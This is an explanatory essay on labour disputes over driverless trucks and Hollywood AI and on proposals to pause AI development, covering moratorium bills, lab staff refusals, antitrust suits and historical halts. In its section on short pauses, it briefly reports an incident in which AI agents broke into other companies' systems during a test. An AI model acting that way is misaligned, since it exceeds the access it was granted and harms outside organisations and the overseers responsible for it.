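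In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required human safety drivers in heavy autonomous trucks for at least five years. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, writing that existing regulation was sufficient and the bill was "not needed at this time." *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) reports that highway safety advocates supported the Teamsters, while technology companies and chambers of commerce opposed the bill. The state's motor vehicle department did not then allow driverless trucks of that size, so the dispute was over whether legislators or regulators would decide when to allow them.

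The legislature passed a similar bill in 2024, and Newsom vetoed that too. It covered vehicles weighing 10,000 pounds or more. It also called for a report on the technology's effects on safety and jobs, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Assembly Bill 2286 (Aguiar-Curry, Cecilia), Autonomous Vehicles (Vetoed)* (2024). Lockridge (2024) writes that the bill would have "effectively banned autonomous trucks." Trucks could still have driven themselves with a person on board, but their owners would have had to pay that person, and saving the driver's wage is much of the financial case for a driverless truck. Railroads, by contrast, had saved enough from diesels to cover a fireman's wage.

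Colorado's legislature passed a bill requiring human operators in trucks by 55 to 9 in the House and 27 to 8 in the Senate. Governor Jared Polis vetoed it on May 29, 2025, arguing that it could hold back technology that might make roads safer, according to Safety+Health's *Colorado governor vetoes bill banning driverless trucks*. Both majorities were large enough to override a veto, but the legislature had already adjourned for the year.

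The Teamsters and their allies have done better at stopping bills than at passing them. By May 2026 labor groups had blocked proposals favorable to autonomous vehicle developers in at least eight states, including New York, Virginia, Oregon and Maryland, according to Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026). Stopping a bill is easier because a single committee can kill it, while passing one takes both chambers and the governor. Blocking works best in states whose existing law keeps driverless vehicles out, but it does nothing in Texas, where the company Aurora began hauling freight without a driver in 2025.

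A law requiring human operators would cover every truck on a state's roads, including those of non-union firms. The Hollywood contracts bind only the companies that sign them, but unions can enforce those contracts now. The Teamsters' vetoed bills gave drivers no legal protection.

### Limiting AI or licensing it

The unions present the Hollywood contracts as limits on AI. Crabtree-Ireland called the many small changes in the actors' 2026 terms, taken together, "a fundamental improvement." Critics reply that the terms on consent and pay mostly set out how studios can use AI legally. Justine Bateman, an actor and director who advised the actors' union on AI during the 2023 talks, urged members to reject that year's contract, in large part because it allowed synthetic performers at all.

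Consent is a weak protection for someone who needs a job. A famous actor can refuse a scan and still expect work, but a background actor who refuses may lose the day's pay to someone who agrees. The 2026 contract requires studios to have "an articulable business reason" for requesting a scan, but they do not automatically have to tell the actor what it is.

Consent also protects only the person who gives it, not other performers who lose work to an AI replica. In May 2025 the game *Fortnite* introduced a Darth Vader who could talk with players in the voice of James Earl Jones, who had died the previous September. Jones's family had approved the replica, but other actors had voiced Vader in games for years. SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the labor board, alleging that the company responsible had replaced union performers' work without bargaining.

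The unions' best defense is that they could not have won a ban. TheWrap considers an outright ban impossible for any union to negotiate, and the 148-day writers' strike did not win one, even though the technology was new and the studios had invested little in it. If the unions had insisted on a ban and lost, studios would have been free to use AI without paying for replicas or disclosing AI-written drafts.

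The critics are right about most of the replica terms, which resemble a license with a minimum price. They are less persuasive about the writers' contract, because making the studio pay the full fee for rewriting an AI draft removes a main reason for generating one, and the staffing rule reserves some jobs for people. The synthetic performer clause could also seriously limit studios if arbitrators interpret "significant additional value" strictly.

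None of these terms guarantees a set amount of work. When writers ratified their contract in 2026, Michele Mulroney, president of the guild's western branch, spoke of "industry contraction." Studios can comply with Article 72 and still make fewer programs, which leaves fewer jobs for the rules to protect.

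## What the record implies for proposals to pause AI

Hollywood's unions bargained over how studios could use AI that other companies had already built. The proposed AI pauses would stop those companies from building more powerful systems. Supporters have mostly asked governments or the companies to impose a pause, so it is unclear whether workers could.

### What each proposal would stop

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover "all key actors," with governments stepping in if the laboratories did not act quickly. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained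 that other AI research and the use of existing systems could continue. No major laboratory paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company four months later.

The institute's statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in." *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who supports the statement, said it merely required adequate safety measures and was not "a moratorium in the usual sense." Medicines face a similar requirement, but a regulator decides when they have met it. The statement did not specify who would judge whether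 scientists agreed or the public approved.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He prefers laws that would slow development, including speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

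A treaty could make such promises binding. Proposed treaties generally limit the computing power anyone may use to train a model and let inspectors check large collections of chips. The halt would end when the members agreed it was safe to continue, or when a major power withdrew.

Senator Bernie Sanders chose a more visible target. His Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers, including half-built ones. Before building could resume, Congress would have to pass laws that, among other things, required federal approval of AI products before release, prevented AI from displacing workers, shared the industry's wealth and let communities reject new data centers. One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium.

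| Proposal | What it would stop | What could continue | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Other research and the use of existing systems | The passing of at least six months |
| 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | Work on less capable AI | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Treaty | Training above a limit on computing power | Training below the limit | Agreement among members, or a major power's withdrawal |
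| Sanders's bill | Building and upgrading AI data centers | Training and using AI in existing data centers | New laws that meet the bill's conditions |

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). In March, the Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, WRTV, 2026). Both versions will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the next one.

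### Unions that build data centers and unions that fear AI

The building trades could enforce a halt on data centers better than almost anyone, because no data center can open until electricians wire it and pipefitters install the cooling. But they have little reason to want one. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that spending on data center construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July and accounted for all of that month's growth in nonresidential building. Excluding data centers, private nonresidential construction spending in June was nearly 8% lower than a year earlier.

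In September, unions representing electricians, plumbers and ironworkers, along with two other unions, joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone in the American Infrastructure Alliance, which will campaign in seven states. Nichols (2026) reports in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* that the group is offering to help write standards for data centers and hopes to head off moratoriums in return.

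Other unions see AI mainly as a threat to jobs. Wilkins reports in *Unions Attack AI for Menacing Human Jobs* that the leaders of the AFL-CIO (the national union federation), the auto workers' union and the American Federation of Teachers appeared with Sanders at an event renewing his call for a pause until displaced workers had safety nets. Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO called the race to advance AI "reckless and dangerous."

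But few of these unions have gone as far as Sanders. Randi Weingarten, president of the teachers' union, has said it does not support a national moratorium on data centers. The union has also accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) describes the AFL-CIO and the Teamsters as seeking limits on particular uses, such as surveillance of workers and driverless trucks. Tyler Turner, president of the office employees' union, dissents most clearly, arguing that all of labor should oppose data centers because of the technology they make possible.

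Stephen Lerner makes a similar appeal in Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026). The public might welcome it, since seven in ten Americans oppose having an AI data center built in their area. The musicians of 1942 had the opposite problem, because their union had almost complete coverage but the public was hostile. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) suggests that construction unions could use their position to demand safety, job protection and a share of the profits. They could probably win substantial concessions, but their threat to stop building is only credible if members would give up the work. Australia's uranium bans failed partly because some unions wanted the mining jobs.

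Chip workers have even more leverage, because a handful of plants in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the advanced chips and memory that AI needs. Samsung's largest union went on strike in 2024, but it wanted better pay and did not object to AI.

### What laboratory staff have done so far

Google's employees came closest to stopping an AI project in 2018. About 4,000 of them signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. A week later it published AI principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

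The signatories made up fewer than one in 20 employees of Google's parent company, and nearly all of them kept working, so their protest was a petition rather than a strike. However, nine engineers refused to build a security feature that Google needed for classified military contracts, and the company postponed it. Google gave way because the contract was small and AI specialists, who could easily find jobs at its rivals, were hard to replace.

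The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including Palantir, so the protest did little to delay the technology. Google's principles outlasted its part in the project, but they were company policy, which employees could not take to an arbitrator. In February 2025, Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance. Hollywood's AI terms, by contrast, are contractually binding on the studios.

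OpenAI's staff have shown that the great majority of a laboratory's employees can act together. In November 2023 the company's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him, and he returned within five days. Conditions were unusually favorable because Microsoft had promised the employees jobs, and many owned shares that would have lost much of their value if the company collapsed. By contrast, staff who refused to train a new model would put the value of their shares at risk.

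Employees have since organized across companies. In July 2026, 1,171 people at the leading laboratories signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research. The signatories, who include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, did not threaten to stop work. Fortune (2026) called the wording "notably careful and slightly vague."

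Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at these two companies have since lost confidence that their employers can safely release their strongest models. Some insiders want training to stop altogether, and several fear that executives will put profit before safety. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

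Mills does not describe any plan for a collective refusal. Some people may resign instead. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did so in September with a public warning. Resignations attract attention but make a later refusal harder to organize, because they remove the people most likely to join it.

### How long the laboratories will need their staff

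Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) described how much of the company's work its models were already doing. Press accounts put Claude's share of the company's code at either 80% (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*) or more than 90% (The Decoder, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*). In its August risk report, the company said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code Anthropic put into production, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

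These figures overstate how well Anthropic could manage without its engineers, who still decide what to build and check the results. In the same August report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

That estimate gives a rough idea of the coverage a refusal would need. Suppose a laboratory has *N* researchers and once needed *n* of them to keep its work going. If AI multiplies each person's output by *m*, the laboratory needs only *n*/*m* people, and a refusal must reach this share of the staff to stop the work:

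*c* = 1 − *n* / (*mN*)

If half the staff could once keep a laboratory's work going, a refusal must include 50% of staff to stop it without AI, 75% if AI doubles each person's output, and 90% if AI multiplies output by five. On Anthropic's August estimate, the required share would still be below 75%, which a staff as united as OpenAI's was in 2023 could reach. But if the required share were 90% or more, a few managers and loyal researchers could defeat the refusal, much as a small workforce at Wapping replaced thousands of printers.

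The formula treats researchers as interchangeable, but a laboratory may depend heavily on the few who know how to run its largest training jobs. It also assumes that AI still needs people to direct it, which is becoming less true. The Next Web reports that at difficult points in real research sessions, Claude's choice of the next step matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% the following April. If this trend continues, laboratory staff will have less leverage in a year or two than they have now.

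### Rivals that keep going

If staff at one AI laboratory refused to work, they would mostly help its competitors. The musicians' union could stop nearly all professional recording in the US and Canada, and British musicians supported it by blocking record exports. AI laboratory staff have no industry-wide union. China has several strong laboratories but does not allow independent unions, so Americans who refused to work could not expect much help from there.

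Sanders's bill would ban exports of AI chips and related hardware to any country without comparable laws. The ban would pressure countries that rely on American technology, but it would not remove the chips they already have, and it would give China another reason to make its own.

Competition among employers would also work against a pause, although it helped the musicians. When Decca broke ranks and settled, the other record companies lost business until they accepted the union's terms too. If one laboratory abandons a pause, its rivals lose business until they do the same.

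Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if they both cooperated. In that case, a promise to pause is unreliable without penalties. Hassabis and Amodei have described a milder problem. If they would rather slow down together than race ahead alone, each needs only to be sure that the others have slowed down, so reliable inspection might be enough. Their statements don't show which situation they are in, because a company planning to defect would say the same thing.

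Short pauses by a single company are possible. Altman said OpenAI had to pause its training after a security breach in July, when its agents broke into other companies' systems during a test. Governments can also impose pauses alone. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks that year to comply with export controls. Neither pause lasted long enough for a rival to gain much.

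### Stockpiled models and chips

The record companies had about five weeks' notice of the 1942 ban and used it to stockpile songs. AI companies would probably have months of notice before a law or treaty took effect. Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI already have a stockpile of unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. A pause like the one proposed in the 2023 letter would stop new training, but the companies could still release models they had already trained.

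AI companies could also use their stockpiled models to do research. Unlike a stockpiled record, a model can help design its successor. A halt on training alone would therefore let some development continue, and inspectors would find research much harder to detect than the construction of a data center.

A pause on training also achieves less if companies can keep buying chips. Suppose a laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, and it plans to train one model in January and another, using twice the computing power, in July. If a pause stops training from January to July but allows chip purchases, the laboratory will skip the first model and can still train the second on time. It loses the revenue and lessons from the first model, so the July model may be somewhat worse, but the delay is much shorter than six months.

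A moratorium on data centers would stop the growth in computing power, but laboratories could still train models on the computers they already had. Combining it with a pause on training would work much better than either measure alone. Sanders's data center bill would also take time to have an effect, because the industry could make better use of existing data centers for months or years before it ran short of computing power.

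### Antitrust law

AI laboratories that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported him the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, SpaceXAI. They argue that the companies agreed to coordinate a slowdown and that this would give subscribers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

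The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government to regulate AI, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their case may be weak, because executives can praise the same essay without agreeing to anything. But the threat of damages could still discourage the detailed talks that a verified pause would need.

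Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government to enable talks among AI companies about slowing development. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. The suspicion is reasonable, since a slowdown designed by the leading companies could also protect them from smaller rivals. A law applying to everyone would avoid the antitrust problem and much of the conflict of interest.

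The law gives workers more freedom than companies to organize a pause. The musicians defeated the government's antitrust suit because the courts treated their ban as a labor dispute. In 1982 the US Supreme Court refused to let a judge halt a dockworkers' boycott of Soviet cargo, although the union's motive was entirely political. Laboratory employees who refused to train a model could make a similar argument. They would have to act without their employers, because the Court held in 1945 that a union loses its antitrust immunity when it joins with companies to restrain trade. The subscribers' lawsuit cites the employees' statement of July 2026, which senior executives signed, as an early sign of coordination.

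Construction workers would have a weaker legal position. In another case from the same Soviet boycott, the Court ruled that the dockworkers had carried out an illegal secondary boycott because they had hurt an American importer they had no dispute with. Electricians usually work for a contractor, so if they refused to wire a data center to pressure OpenAI, the contractor might well sue.

### Whether money could settle it

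Employers ended most disputes over jobs by compensating workers. Compensation does not make a dangerous model safer, so workers who refuse over safety should be harder to buy off, as the British government found when seamen refused to dump nuclear waste. But the seamen had no financial stake in dumping. Employees of AI laboratories often own shares worth more than their salaries and would lose money if the company stopped, so it does not need to pay them extra to continue.

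Companies could meet some of the demands in Sanders's bill by paying for union jobs, lower electricity bills and a public share of their profits. They have more reason to resist the safety review, because requiring federal approval of new models would restrict what they could release. The bill requires all of these before the moratorium ends, but a later Congress could change the law to settle for the jobs and the money and drop the safety review. The musicians made a similar exchange when they accepted a royalty and left radio stations free to play records.

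The building trades have in effect already reached their own settlement, because data centers bring them work and OpenAI has formal partnerships with their unions. This leaves fewer workers who would hold out for safety terms.

### Agreeing on terms or gaining time

The musicians' experience is a good argument for agreeing on terms before a pause starts. Petrillo called his ban without making a demand and could not tell senators clearly what he wanted. A pause on AI without terms would fare worse, because its participants would be rivals. If they had not agreed on what counts as safe, the most impatient company could declare its models safe enough and resume, and the others would have no shared standard for disputing the claim. Inspectors also need access and equipment before they can check anything. The July statement concedes that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to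 control the pace of AI.

Voluntary promises are a poor substitute for a pause. Six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Like Google's principles, the accord relies on the companies that made it to police themselves.

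But negotiations take time, and AI is improving while they go on. England's threshers won no terms, yet they may have kept their winter work for another decade. Delay could be worth far more if it lowers the risk of a catastrophe. Waiting a year is worthwhile if the reduction in the probability of a catastrophe, multiplied by the loss it would cause, is greater than the benefit the world gives up by waiting. If that loss is 100 times the benefit given up, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than one percentage point.

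The weakness of this argument is that nobody knows *d*. It could be large if researchers used the year to learn how to control advanced models, or if legislatures used it to pass laws. It would be close to zero if companies spent the year buying chips, and it could be negative if careful companies stopped and careless ones caught up. A delay is therefore valuable mainly when every company stops and researchers or legislatures use the time.

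The 1983 suspension of dumping nuclear waste at sea suggests that a halt can start with only a few terms. Governments agreed on what would stop, for how long and who would review the evidence, then settled everything else over the next ten years. A pause on AI could begin the same way, with a limit on computing power, inspectors and a date for review. It would be much harder to keep, because AI companies would give up enormous revenue and could hide some of the work, whereas a government can store drums of waste cheaply and everyone can see a ship leave port.

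### Using a technology and inventing it

Nearly all the workers in these disputes resisted a machine that already existed. New York's printers kept typesetting computers out of their own newspapers, but manufacturers kept improving the computers for other customers. A skeptic could fairly conclude that labor history offers little guidance on halting development, which depends on a small number of well-paid specialists who usually want their invention to succeed.

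The objection is correct that researchers who refuse to develop an idea have less leverage than dockworkers who refuse to unload a container, because someone else can still have the idea. It applies less to the lessons about enforcement. Google's principles covered what the company would develop, and like many workplace promises, they failed because the company could change them whenever it liked. AI also blurs the distinction between development and use. Laboratories use each model to help build the next, so limiting the use of models inside the laboratory would also limit development.

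The closest precedent for a halt to development is the decision by biologists in 1974 to put off certain gene-splicing experiments. They met at Asilomar, California, the following February and agreed to resume most of the work under safety precautions that grew stricter with the risk. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into guidelines for the research it funded, and it still enforces a revised version. The halt lasted less than a year and led to lasting rules. But it covered a small academic field in which most American researchers depended on one public agency for money, whereas AI companies raise money from investors who expect them to keep developing the technology.
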